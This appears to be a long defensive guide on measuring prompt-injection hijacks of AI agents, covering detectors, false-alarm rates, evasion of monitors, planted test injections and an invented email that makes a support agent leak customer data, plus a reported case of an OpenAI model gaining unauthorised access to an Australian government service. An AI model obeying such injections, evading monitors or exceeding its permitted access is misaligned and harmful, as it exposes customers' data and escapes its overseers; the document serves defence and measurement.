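A tool-call monitor compares the agent's actions with the user's request, using either a language model or a statistical model trained on past sessions. It can detect an attack without recognising the attacker's wording, for example when the user asks about a kettle and the agent emails a customer's order history to a stranger. Detection is harder when the customer did ask for a refund and the agent pays it into the wrong account. If the agent only gives the customer a fraudulent payment address in its reply, there is no tool call to examine.

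#### Rules on outgoing data

Ordinary software can check recipients, web links and amounts against fixed limits. Each call that the company's email rule blocks is also a valuable alert, because the model has already attempted a forbidden action. But the March incidents showed that such a rule misses leaks to an approved address that an attacker has taken over, and that it does not cover changes to a delivery address.

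#### User reports

Customers sometimes notice consequences that no software checks, such as a parcel that never arrives. But their reports come late, and the customer in the kettle case had no reason to complain because the answer was good. Reports can also be misfiled. If a customer tells the support agent that it gave her the wrong bank details, her report may be logged as a billing complaint, so the company needs a way to pass such complaints to the security team.

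#### Judging the coverage of several detectors

Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, describes work at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, on measuring detection of ordinary computer intrusions. She distinguishes a signal's precision from its robustness, which is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid. A known phrase from an old injection is precise, but an attacker can easily reword it. An outgoing email is a robust signal of data theft by email because the attacker can't avoid it, but it is imprecise because nearly all of the agent's emails are harmless.

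Feffer also objects to marking an attack technique as "covered" just because one rule mentions it. If there are eight known ways to carry out the technique and the rules detect two, she would report 2/8. The hypothetical company could do the same with the channel-action pairs in its test plan, recording which detector should detect each one.

### Why most alerts are false

Precision is the share of alerts that are real hijacks. Suppose a company has N sessions. Let h be the share of sessions with a hijack, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The detector raises N × h × s true alerts and N × (1 − h) × f false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N:

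precision = (h × s) / (h × s + (1 − h) × f)

Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 sessions in a hypothetical month are hijacked and the rest are harmless. A detector with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would raise 8 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision would be 0.08%, or one real hijack in about 1,250 alerts. If each alert took an analyst ten minutes, the company would need more than ten full-time analysts to review them all.

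The same detector would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of hijacked and harmless sessions, where almost 99% of its alerts would be real. The result differs only because hijacks make up a larger share of the test sessions, an effect statisticians call the base-rate problem. For half of the company's alerts to be real at the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 8 in a million.

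*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting deceptive interactions, gives a similar example. A defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision, the share of its interventions that are against real attacks, is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% when 0.1% are. The paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of interactions.

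The invented company could run the detector only on the 20,000 sessions a month in which the agent pays a refund, changes an address or emails someone new. If 9 of the 10 hijacks are among them, the detector would raise about 7 true alerts and 200 false ones, a precision of 3.5%. It would miss the tenth hijack. The false-positive rate may also be higher in these sessions, since unusual requests can look suspicious.

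### What raising the threshold costs

Most detectors score each session and issue an alert if the score reaches a threshold. A manager with 10,000 alerts and three analysts will want to raise the threshold. The figures in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 1% | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
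| Medium | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| High | 30% | 0.01% | 3 | 100 | 2.9% |

The high threshold may be the right choice because the analysts can investigate 103 alerts properly, but it misses 7 of the 10 hijacks. If the company confirmed every true alert, moving from the low threshold to the high one would cut its annual incident count from 96 to 36 without preventing any hijacks.

Some detectors have a much worse trade-off between detection and false alarms. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about 73% of the AgentDojo injections in Liu's test but flagged 20% of harmless outputs. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% lowered the detection rate to 2.1%.

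A detector may have no good threshold. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tested them on harmless prompts about security and related topics, drawn from public collections. Their best detector wrongly flagged about a third of these prompts. No threshold gave any of the three both high accuracy on ordinary test data and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on these prompts. In one run on a larger set of difficult harmless prompts, 32% scored at least 0.9 out of 1, so a modestly higher threshold would still have flagged most of them. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so these rates don't predict false alarms in a shop's ordinary traffic.

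### What a high AUROC can hide

Researchers and vendors often summarise a detector's performance with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hijacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

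This number measures ranking quality across all thresholds and doesn't depend on how common hijacks are. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates ranking from deployment, where the detector must allow or block each prompt without raising too many false alarms. A detector that ranks prompts well can still be unusable in deployment.

In October 2026, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki measured the difference for detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls, in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They first audited eleven earlier evaluations. In test sets that mixed attacks with harmless sessions, 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks or other anomalies, and no evaluation varied that share. Six of the evaluations did not test on data from a second source.

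#### Rare attacks

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. One detector used a simple statistical model of the agent's behavior, including which tools it called, how many calls it made, and how long the tools' outputs were. They set the detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.879. On the test data it flagged 77.1% of attacked sessions and 19.2% of harmless ones. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so roughly 80% of its alerts were real. At a 2% attack rate, the formula gives

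(0.02 × 0.771) / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.076

That is 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The invented company, with 10 hijacks in a million sessions, would get about 192,000 false alerts and fewer than 8 true ones.

Precision also depended on the type of harmless sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the harmless traffic used to measure it.

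#### New tools and new benchmarks

New tools also made detection less reliable. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from a detector that read the sequence of calls, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Randomly hiding some of the names during training prevented most of this decline. A company that gives its agent a new tool, such as one for issuing refunds, should recheck its detector as well as the agent.

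Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance at separating 2,294 hijacked AgentDojo session recordings from 392 harmless ones, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The hijacks were detectable, since the same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. The detectors trained on AgentDrift had probably learned peculiarities of that dataset. The one that scored best on AgentDrift, with an AUROC of 0.999, read the full text of each session, so it could have used cues such as the word "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but under 5% of the attacked ones.

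#### A monitor that did transfer

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did better on AgentDojo. It gives a language model the user's original request and the steps taken so far, and has it judge whether the latest step serves an aim that didn't come from the user. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 without training on either benchmark. But its released decision rule flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, for a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate.

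With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model, the rule flagged only 3.8% of harmless AgentDojo sessions, and precision rose to 0.320. On AgentDrift, precision with the same model was 0.054. Even at a 3.8% false-positive rate, the hypothetical company would get about 38,000 false alerts a month.

The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the detectors. In one check, Abbasi and colleagues changed a session feature that attackers can control, and the simple detector's sensitivity fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still hijack an agent. All of these detectors could do worse than their published figures against a determined attacker.

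The study is limited because AgentDrift is synthetic, the sample has only 392 harmless AgentDojo sessions, and the researchers tested transfer in one direction only. The 2% attack rate is an assumption, though a company with fewer hijacks would get even lower precision. The monitor's result may be too favorable because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo. Even with these limits, AUROC remains a poor buying criterion. A buyer should ask for the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold and then measure it on its own traffic.

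### From an alert to a recorded incident

An analyst must triage each alert, deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists questions for establishing an incident's scope. Staff should find out which sessions were involved, what content the agent retrieved, which records it opened, which tools it called and whether any data was sent externally.

Suppose the invented company suffers 120 hijacks in a year and uses the medium threshold. The later percentages are invented too.

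| Stage | Share that continues | Hijacks left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on the attacker's instruction | | 120 |
| A detector raises an alert | 60% | 72 |
| An analyst investigates it | 50% | 36 |
| The analyst recognises a probable hijack | 75% | 27 |
| The logs are good enough to confirm it | 67% | 18 |

Staff then apply the incident definition and group repeated attacks. The company has confirmed only 15% of its hijacks, although its detector has a sensitivity of 60%. To estimate the share of hijacks that the whole process confirms, the company would have to plant attacks and track how many end up confirmed.

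After an alert is raised, the largest loss comes from closing it without investigation. When a queue grows too long, someone closes the oldest thousand alerts at once or writes a rule that closes every low-scoring alert after a week. If the software marks them all as false alarms, nobody can later tell which ones an analyst examined. Staff should work on the most dangerous alerts first, such as those about blocked emails and completed refunds, rather than in order of arrival.

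Even a careful analyst can close an alert about a real hijack. An email to an approved supplier looks normal unless the analyst compares it with what the customer asked. When the full text has expired or the log lacks the tool's arguments, the accurate result is "undetermined". If staff enter "false alarm" instead, poor logging will lower the company's incident count.

After confirming one hijack, staff can find some of the attacks that the detectors missed. In the case of the kettle email, they can search every session for the email's hash. If 40 sessions retrieved it and the detectors flagged only one, staff can check the tool calls in the other 39. This search avoids the base-rate problem because every session it returns contained the attack.

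Some companies use a language model to shorten the queue of alerts. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI tools that analyse evidence. An alert about an injection usually contains the injected text, which could also manipulate the model reviewing it. The company should run such a tool in isolation and not let it close alerts on its own.

### The detection record

OWASP recommends logging each triage decision with the time, the reason and the person responsible. The company could keep one record per alert with these fields. The example is one of the emails its rule blocked in March.

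| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Number 4127, 12 March, 10:32 |
| Session | Session number, and the customer's code instead of her name |
| Detector | Tool-call monitor, version 3, score 0.91 against a threshold of 0.85 |
| Content | Source and hash of the kettle email, and the date the full text expires |
| Action | Customer lookup completed, email to an unknown address blocked |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, tools, permissions and filters |
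| Approval | None requested |
| Outcome | Near miss |
| Decision | Analyst's name, time and reason |
| Missing evidence | None |
| Related incident | The kettle incident |

The outcome field needs at least six options: hijack, near miss, failed attempt, false alarm, undetermined and not investigated. Failed attempts need their own option because the detector correctly identified an attack, even though the agent resisted it. Abbasi and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck, running on Llama, flagged 21% of unsuccessful attacks. Those alerts lower the precision, but the company can still learn from them which channels attackers are trying.

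The company also needs a daily record of how many sessions each detector screened, when it was switched off and when anyone changed its threshold. Otherwise, a week with a broken detector would look like a week without attacks. Staff should open a record for every hijack discovered without an alert, such as through a customer's complaint, and note which detectors examined the session and what scores they gave. These hijack records are the company's only direct evidence from live traffic of what its detectors miss.

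## What a count of zero incidents shows

Suppose the invented company's staff work through their April alerts, find no hijacks and report zero AI security incidents. *Metrics for the unmeasurable*, an essay on how large software organisations measure security, points out that a company can't know what share of intrusions it detects, because the total includes the ones it missed. But it can estimate how large that total might be.

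### Four explanations

| Explanation | What might have happened in April | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacked | No injection reached the agent | A search of emails, delivery notes and chats finds no hostile text |
| The attacks failed | The agent received 1,000 injections, and none led to a completed action | Logs of failed attempts and near misses, and low success rates in recent tests |
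| The company missed the hijacks | 20 injections worked, and nobody noticed | Staff and detectors also miss attacks that testers plant |
| The company found hijacks but didn't count them | Staff confirmed 3 and recorded them as something else | Detection records or billing complaints that don't match the incident list |

More than one of these can be true in the same month. The last is the easiest to check, because someone only has to compare the detection records with the incident list and ask which threshold the company used.

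Records of failed attempts help distinguish between the other three explanations. If the detectors logged 300 failed attempts in April, attackers were active and at least part of the monitoring was working. But the detectors may catch only crude attacks, which the agent resists anyway, and miss the subtle ones that succeed.

If the detectors logged nothing, the company should first check that they were running. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that looked for plausible but false output caused by accidental failures in an AI system, not by attacks. Before switching the monitor from trial mode to live alerts, Wu found that its launch program never loaded the live-mode setting, so it would have stayed in trial mode indefinitely and alerted nobody. Once live, it raised no alerts in 12 days. Following reporting rules that Wu had set in advance, the paper gives the monitor's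 precision as "undefined" rather than claiming a perfect record.

### How many hijacks a zero allows

Let H be the number of hijacks the company should expect in a month like April, and s the chance that it confirms any one of them. If hijacks occur independently, the chance of confirming none is

e^(−H × s)

As with a clean test result, setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

H ≈ 3/s

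| Sensitivity (s) | 95% upper limit on expected hijacks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 80% | 3.75 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 5% | 60 |
| Unknown | No limit |

Even with perfect detection, a count of zero for one month only supports an upper limit of 3 hijacks a month, because a company that averages three a month will have a month with none about 5% of the time. The limit grows without bound as sensitivity, the share of hijacks the company detects, approaches zero. A company that knows nothing about its sensitivity therefore can't derive any limit from a count of zero.

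The limit depends on the sensitivity of the whole process, from the hijack to a confirmed entry in the records. In the earlier invented example, the detector raised alerts for 60% of hijacks, but staff confirmed only 15% of all hijacks. The correct limit is therefore 20 hijacks, but the company would get 5 if it used the 60% figure.

The limit describes the average for months like April, not what happened in April. At 80% sensitivity, the company would miss both hijacks only 4% of the time if there had been two, so it can be fairly sure that April had no more than one. But the average is the better guide to future months, because good luck in April doesn't make hijacks less likely in May.

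A longer run of zeros lowers the monthly limit. If the company had confirmed no hijacks for a year with a sensitivity of 40%, the limit would be 7.5 for the whole year, or about 0.6 a month. The calculation assumes that the agent, its attackers and its detectors stayed about the same all year, which is unlikely for an agent that changes every two weeks.

Repeated attacks raise the limit. A detector that misses the kettle email once will probably miss it every time, so 20 sessions with the same email are closer to one chance of detection than to 20. At 40% sensitivity, the limit would then be 7.5 separate attacks, or 150 hijacks if each attack hijacked 20 sessions.

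### A gate that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated check with human review of the same conversations. The study examined an agent that takes food and drink orders, using test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

These were quality defects, not attacks. Typical examples from the wider study are an agent adding a phantom item to the cart or failing to place an order the customer has clearly confirmed. The study therefore provides no estimate of how many hijacks a security monitor misses.

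The gate also didn't use scores that the system already had. A language model scored each conversation on how well the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. The gate failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

In a set of 220 rounds, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of the 220. Of the 125 notes, 114 described problems with the order confirmation or the cart, and the judge scored 113 of those under brand voice because it had no better category. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded.

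This zero therefore falls largely under "found but not counted". The same thing could happen at the invented company if a tool-call monitor logged "unexpected recipient" and no analyst read the log. Connecting the log to the alert queue would help in that case, but a better detector wouldn't.

The gate caught none of the 23 defects, a recall of 0% (95% interval 0% to 14.3%). In another batch, it caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. The data come from only one agent. Zhang and colleagues also chose scenarios with many of the kinds of defect the gate handled worst, so it would probably do better on ordinary traffic. The count of 23 defects depends on one analyst's judgement.

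### Whether a formula can correct a zero

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They often use the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of harmless sessions that the detector correctly leaves alone, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. If a is the flagged share and f is the false-positive rate, the formula becomes

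true share = (a − f) / (s − f)

Correcting a detector's flag rate for its errors means subtracting the flags that would appear if no session were hijacked, then scaling up the rest to allow for missed cases. If a detector flags 10% of sessions and has 20% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, the estimated share of hijacked sessions is 0.09/0.19, or about 47%.

The formula works badly on raw alerts when hijacks are rare. In the earlier invented month, with 10 hijacks in 1,000,000 sessions, 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags about 10,008 sessions, and the formula correctly returns 10 hijacks. But if the company measured the false-positive rate as 1.01%, the formula would return about minus 117 hijacks. R Documentation's *epi.prev*, the manual page for a statistical function that makes this calculation, says the estimate falls below zero whenever the flagged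 share is lower than the false-positive rate. The function then warns that the result is invalid.

The company should instead use hijacks that staff have confirmed. If careful investigation has removed the false alarms, f is close to zero and the formula becomes the confirmed share divided by s. With 12 confirmed hijacks and 60% sensitivity, the estimate is 20 hijacks, and with none confirmed, it is zero at any sensitivity.

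Zhang and colleagues conclude that a near-zero rate from such a gate is uninformative about the true rate. They are right that multiplying a count of zero cannot correct it, but a company can still calculate an upper limit if it knows the gate's sensitivity from independent data. If another gate was known to catch 20% of defective rounds, raised no false alarms and flagged none of 100 rounds, the 95% upper limit would be about 15 expected defective rounds. That range is wide, but it rules out half the rounds being defective.

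Zhang and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that nobody can put an upper limit on the true rate "without independent (human) data". This holds for their own gate, because its measured sensitivity could be anything from zero to 14.3%, and at zero there is no upper limit. The invented company is in the same position until it measures its sensitivity.

### Planting harmless injections

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant injections in the live system and see how many the company detects. Testers could create a fictitious customer and send the support mailbox an email about a product that doesn't exist. The email would contain a hidden instruction to send that customer's details to an address the testers control. A tester would then ask the agent about the product. Real customers' sessions shouldn't retrieve the email, because no real customer would ask about that product.

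The testers should count only injections that work, because an attack that the agent ignores does not test how well the company detects hijacks. The analysts must not know which sessions the testers planted, or they will investigate those sessions more carefully than usual. One manager can keep the list of planted sessions and step in before anyone shuts down the agent or notifies a regulator.

If 50 planted injections work and the company detects 20, its estimated sensitivity is 0.40, and a count of zero incidents in the same month gives a limit of 3/0.40, or 7.5 hijacks. With only 50 injections, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from 0.28 to 0.54, and the low end gives a limit of about 11. If the company detected 80 of 200 working injections, the low end would be about 0.33 and the limit about 9.

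The company can also include this uncertainty in a single calculation. The manual page *prevSeSp function* describes such a calculation, which uses Lang and Reiczigel's 2014 method. It uses the number of known positives behind the sensitivity estimate, here 50, to widen the final interval.

The calculation can't correct for planted attacks that are easier to catch than real ones. Testers tend to reuse techniques they know, and the detector's builders probably knew them too. If the company catches 40% of planted attacks but only 10% of real ones, the correct limit is 30 hijacks, not 7.5. The difference can be large. Wu's monitor caught all 6 examples of the patterns it was designed for and none of 4 new ones. Those samples are very small, but the first result alone would have suggested near-perfect detection.

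Planted attacks can also be harder to catch than real ones. If the testers' address is on the list of approved recipients, the rule on outgoing email won't raise an alert for emails sent to it, although it would for emails sent to many real attackers.

An average sensitivity can hide a weak channel. Suppose the company caught 19 of 25 injections planted in chats but only 1 of 25 in delivery notes, for a combined sensitivity of 40%. If attackers used only delivery notes, the sensitivity would be about 4% and the limit about 75. The company should therefore calculate sensitivity for each channel and technique. It should also use recent attacks from outside its own test suite and change the planted attacks before analysts learn to recognise them.

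The company also has to exclude planted sessions from its incident count. In Wu's system, automated tests added invented failures to the live monitoring history about three times a day for roughly two months. A marker that only the manager can see would let the company remove its planted sessions before counting.

### Reviewing sessions at random

The company can also choose sessions at random, without regard to alerts, and have trained staff read the full records. If they find no hijacks in 2,000 sessions, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.15% on the hijack rate. In a month with 1,000,000 sessions, a rate at that limit would mean about 1,500 hijacks.

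This limit is 200 times as high as the limit of 7.5 from planted injections, but it doesn't depend on the planted attacks resembling real ones. A reviewer can notice a kind of attack that no tester has thought of and no detector recognises. Random review would also reveal a large failure, such as an attack that worked in 1% of sessions, because a sample of 2,000 sessions would include about 20 hijacks.

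Reading session records is a slow way to look for rare attacks. At five minutes each, 2,000 records take about 167 hours to read, or roughly a month's work for one person. To lower the upper limit on hijacks to 10 a month, staff would have to read 300,000 records, which would take 25,000 hours.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hijack they read. In a check by Zhang and colleagues, two people independently read the same 80 conversations without seeing the automated scores. One flagged defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most disagreements were real defects that one reader missed. If the invented company's reviewers noticed only 60% of hijacks, the limit would rise from 1,500 to 2,500. Having two people read some of the same sessions would help the company estimate how many hijacks its reviewers miss.

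If staff replace sessions that have incomplete logs, their sample excludes any hijacks that happened while logging was broken. They should keep those sessions in the sample, mark them "undetermined" and report how many there were.

A company can get a more useful limit by sampling where a hijack would do the most damage. Suppose staff sample 2,000 of the 20,000 sessions in which the agent paid a refund, changed an address or emailed someone new. If all are clean, the limit is about 30 hijacks among the 20,000. This limit doesn't cover the other 980,000 sessions, where an attacker could still have made the agent give a customer a fraudulent payment address.

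### Comparing two sources

When a company has found some hijacks, it can estimate how many it missed by comparing the hijacks found in two independent ways. This is the animal-counting method it used earlier to estimate how many unlisted AI systems it had.

Suppose that in another quarter, detectors lead staff to 12 hijacks and customer complaints lead them to 8, with 3 in common. The detectors found 3 of the 8 hijacks that customers reported, or 37.5%. If they found the same share of all hijacks, the total is

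12 × 8 / 3 = 32

Together, the two sources found 17 different hijacks, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on an overlap of only 3 hijacks. With an overlap of 2, the total would be 48, and with 4 it would be 24. A common correction for small samples gives about 28, with a rough 95% range from the 17 already found to about 44. The estimate also depends on staff matching the records correctly. If the detection record has a session number and the complaint has only a customer's name, staff may count one hijack as two, which makes the overlap too small.

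The method assumes that each source is equally likely to detect a hijack whether or not the other does. But some hijacks are more likely to show up in both. A refund to the wrong account can trigger an alert and a complaint, while the kettle email may trigger neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The true total could be well above 32 if many hijacks are silent data leaks.

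The estimate can also be too high. If staff respond to an alert by contacting the customer and reversing the refund, the customer has no reason to complain, so the overlap shrinks. The company should therefore record what each source would have found without the other, as far as it can tell.

The company can't apply this method directly to a quarter with zero incidents, because the formula divides by zero when there is no overlap. It can instead use the sensitivity estimated from the other quarter. At that sensitivity, 37.5%, a later count of zero would give a limit of 8 hijacks. The sensitivity estimate is based on only 8 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 14% to 69%, and at the low end the limit is about 22. Unlike the planted-injection estimate, it comes from real attacks, although only those that customers noticed.

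### Whether anyone was attacking

These methods concern missed hijacks, but a company may also want to know whether it faced any attacks. For agents that read the web, outside measurements give some idea. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and two services that index internet-connected machines.

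The 1.2 billion addresses yielded 12,075 of the injections, on 9,676 pages. The other 3,312 don't help to estimate how common injections are, because they came from the two indexing services, where the researchers searched directly for suspicious phrases. At the rate found among the addresses, an agent that opened a million pages at random would meet about 8 with an injection. Real agents don't browse at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found higher rates in some categories, including job listings and shopping.

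#### Why the search undercounts

The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and then checked the matches to exclude pages that only discussed prompt injection. This search misses any injection that contains none of those phrases, and it would probably have missed the kettle email.

The search also misses many disguised instructions, as well as instructions in other languages or inside images. The crawl doesn't cover most pages behind a login, and a site can show an injection to AI agents and an ordinary page to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. They did not search private mailboxes or delivery notes, the channels that matter most to the invented company.

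#### Why many of the injections weren't malicious

Many site owners used injections to protect their content or identify automated visitors. The researchers classed 4,093 injections as data protection, such as instructions not to train on a page, and 3,096 as attempts to identify AI systems. For example, a form might contain an instruction for any AI filling it in to include a particular word. An injection could belong to more than one category, so adding these counts wouldn't give an exact share.

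Another 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. It is hostile to the system reading the page, but it was usually meant for programs copying the site's content. Only 13 injections were meant to extract secrets or system prompts, the category closest to the kettle attack. A company that counted every hidden instruction as a malicious attempt would greatly overstate the number of people trying to steal information.

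#### How often the injections worked

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. Small models followed it in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, which removes clues that the instruction was hidden. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's reply doesn't prove that the attack failed.

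These models only summarised pages and had no tools, so the 8% isn't a hijack rate for agents, but it gives a rough sense of scale. At that rate, an agent that met 8 injections in a million random pages would follow fewer than one on average. If such an agent had no recorded hijacks in a month, it could easily be because none happened.

That reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses a particular company, studies its agent and writes to its support mailbox. If an agent reads millions of web pages and has a count of zero incidents, the web figures make it unlikely that nobody attacked it, but they don't measure how many attackers target the invented company's agent.

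### Incidents that surface months later

A count that is zero when a company reports it can rise long afterwards. In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model found a way to run commands on the service and retrieve internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

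None of the published accounts reports this as prompt injection, but the case shows how late an organisation can discover what an agent did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the access |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
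| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |

These dates come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the access, and the agency learned of it after 84 days. If either organisation had published an incident count on 1 July, the count would have omitted this case. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

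OpenAI told the agency by email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement, relayed by IT-Online, listed credentials among the items retrieved. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, OpenAI also added another government service to its account, where a model researching wildfires had used crafted queries to infer information about the service's database that was not meant to be public.

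Delays in discovering hijacks temporarily raise the limit. Suppose the invented company eventually confirms 40% of its hijacks, but only a quarter of those within a month. A month after April ends, its sensitivity for April is about 10%, so a count of zero gives a limit of 30 hijacks. If the count is still zero after enough time for the late confirmations, the limit falls to 7.5. Using 40% too early would understate how many hijacks could have happened in April.

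Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July prompted OpenAI to search earlier activity for other affected organisations, which is how it found the Medicare access. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

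## Reporting the figures and setting targets

Suppose the invented company confirms no incidents between April and June. Its old one-line report would list only quarterly tests and zero incidents. Its staff have now measured much more than that, and the results fit on one page.

### A one-page report

The entries are invented and continue the company's earlier figures.

| Figure | April to June | Decision it supports |
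|---|---|---|
| Running versions tested | 6 of 25 live systems (24%), including the support agent | Which systems to test next, and which to restrict until then |
| Last full adaptive test of the support agent | Finished 2 May, three changes ago. No hijacks in 1,600 attempts, so a 95% upper limit of about 0.2% | Whether to bring the next deep test forward |
| Findings past their deadline | 22 of 40 have no successful retest | Whether to switch off the affected tools |
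| Incidents by severity | None confirmed. January to March revised from 1 (low) to 2 (1 low, 1 medium) | What to fix first, and whom to notify |
| Near misses | 61, of which the email rule stopped 55 | Whether anyone may loosen that rule |
| Measured sensitivity, support agent | Staff confirmed 20 of 50 planted hijacks (40%, 95% interval 28% to 54%) | Whether to spend more on detection |
| Limit on undetected hijacks, support agent | 7.5 for the quarter, or about 11 at the low end of the sensitivity interval | Whether the agent should keep all its permissions |

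Open Security Architecture's *Security Metrics and Measurement*, a design guide for security teams, recommends showing executives no more than five to seven figures. For each one, the company should know what it would do if the figure got worse. The guide also warns that averages can hide a serious problem in one place, so four of the rows name the support agent.

Two of the entries need a footnote. The 0.2% limit holds only if all 1,600 attempts are independent. If the 100 attempts at each of the agent's 16 channel-action pairs always succeeded or failed together, the limit would be about 17%. The limit of 7.5 hijacks covers only the support agent. Nobody has planted attacks in the other 24 systems, so a count of zero there sets no upper limit on hijacks in those systems.

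The old report supports a few decisions. A customer whose contract requires quarterly tests can confirm that they took place, and a lawyer can see that staff know of no incident that requires notification. But it doesn't help the security team plan. As *Metrics for the unmeasurable* points out, a team would probably choose much the same work for the next half-year whether it had seen four breaches or none. With the one-page report, the board could see that the company had confirmed fixes for fewer than half of its overdue findings and that a single email rule was preventing most of the damage.

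### How a target of zero can distort the count

Suppose the head of security gets a bonus if the year ends with zero incidents. She can earn it without lying. She can raise the detectors' threshold, which in an earlier example cut the annual count from 96 to 36 without preventing any hijacks. Her staff can file a leaked address as a misdirected email and a fraudulent refund as a billing error. If an analyst finds a suspicious session on 20 December, the investigation can run into January. Each of these choices has an innocent explanation, so an auditor would struggle to show that anyone made it for the bonus.

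Open Security Architecture describes similar behaviour as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Analysts whose managers count closed tickets will close some without investigating them, and staff who expect blame will leave incidents unreported. The guide gives no data on how often either happens. Most research on under-reporting concerns workplace injuries, which employers also count using reports from people who may suffer for reporting.

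### Evidence from workplace injuries

In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) anonymously surveyed 1,020 apprentices in three US training programmes. Fewer than half (46%) said that workers on their current site reported injuries all or most of the time. The figure was 24% on sites that disciplined or threatened injured workers, compared with 48% on other sites (ratio 0.51, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.78).

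Frequent reporting was about 25% more common on sites that offered individuals or crews prizes for low injury counts, while rewards for supervisors made no measurable difference. But one apprentice described the attitude that critics of such rewards fear: "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days."

The survey measured workers' impressions, and only 70 of the respondents in the comparison worked on sites that disciplined workers for injuries. Those sites may also have had worse managers in other ways. Occupational Health & Safety (2026), a trade magazine, cites the halved reporting rate in a warning about programmes that celebrate "zero injuries". But Lipscomb and colleagues found the lower rate where employers punished injured workers, which is different from celebrating a good record.

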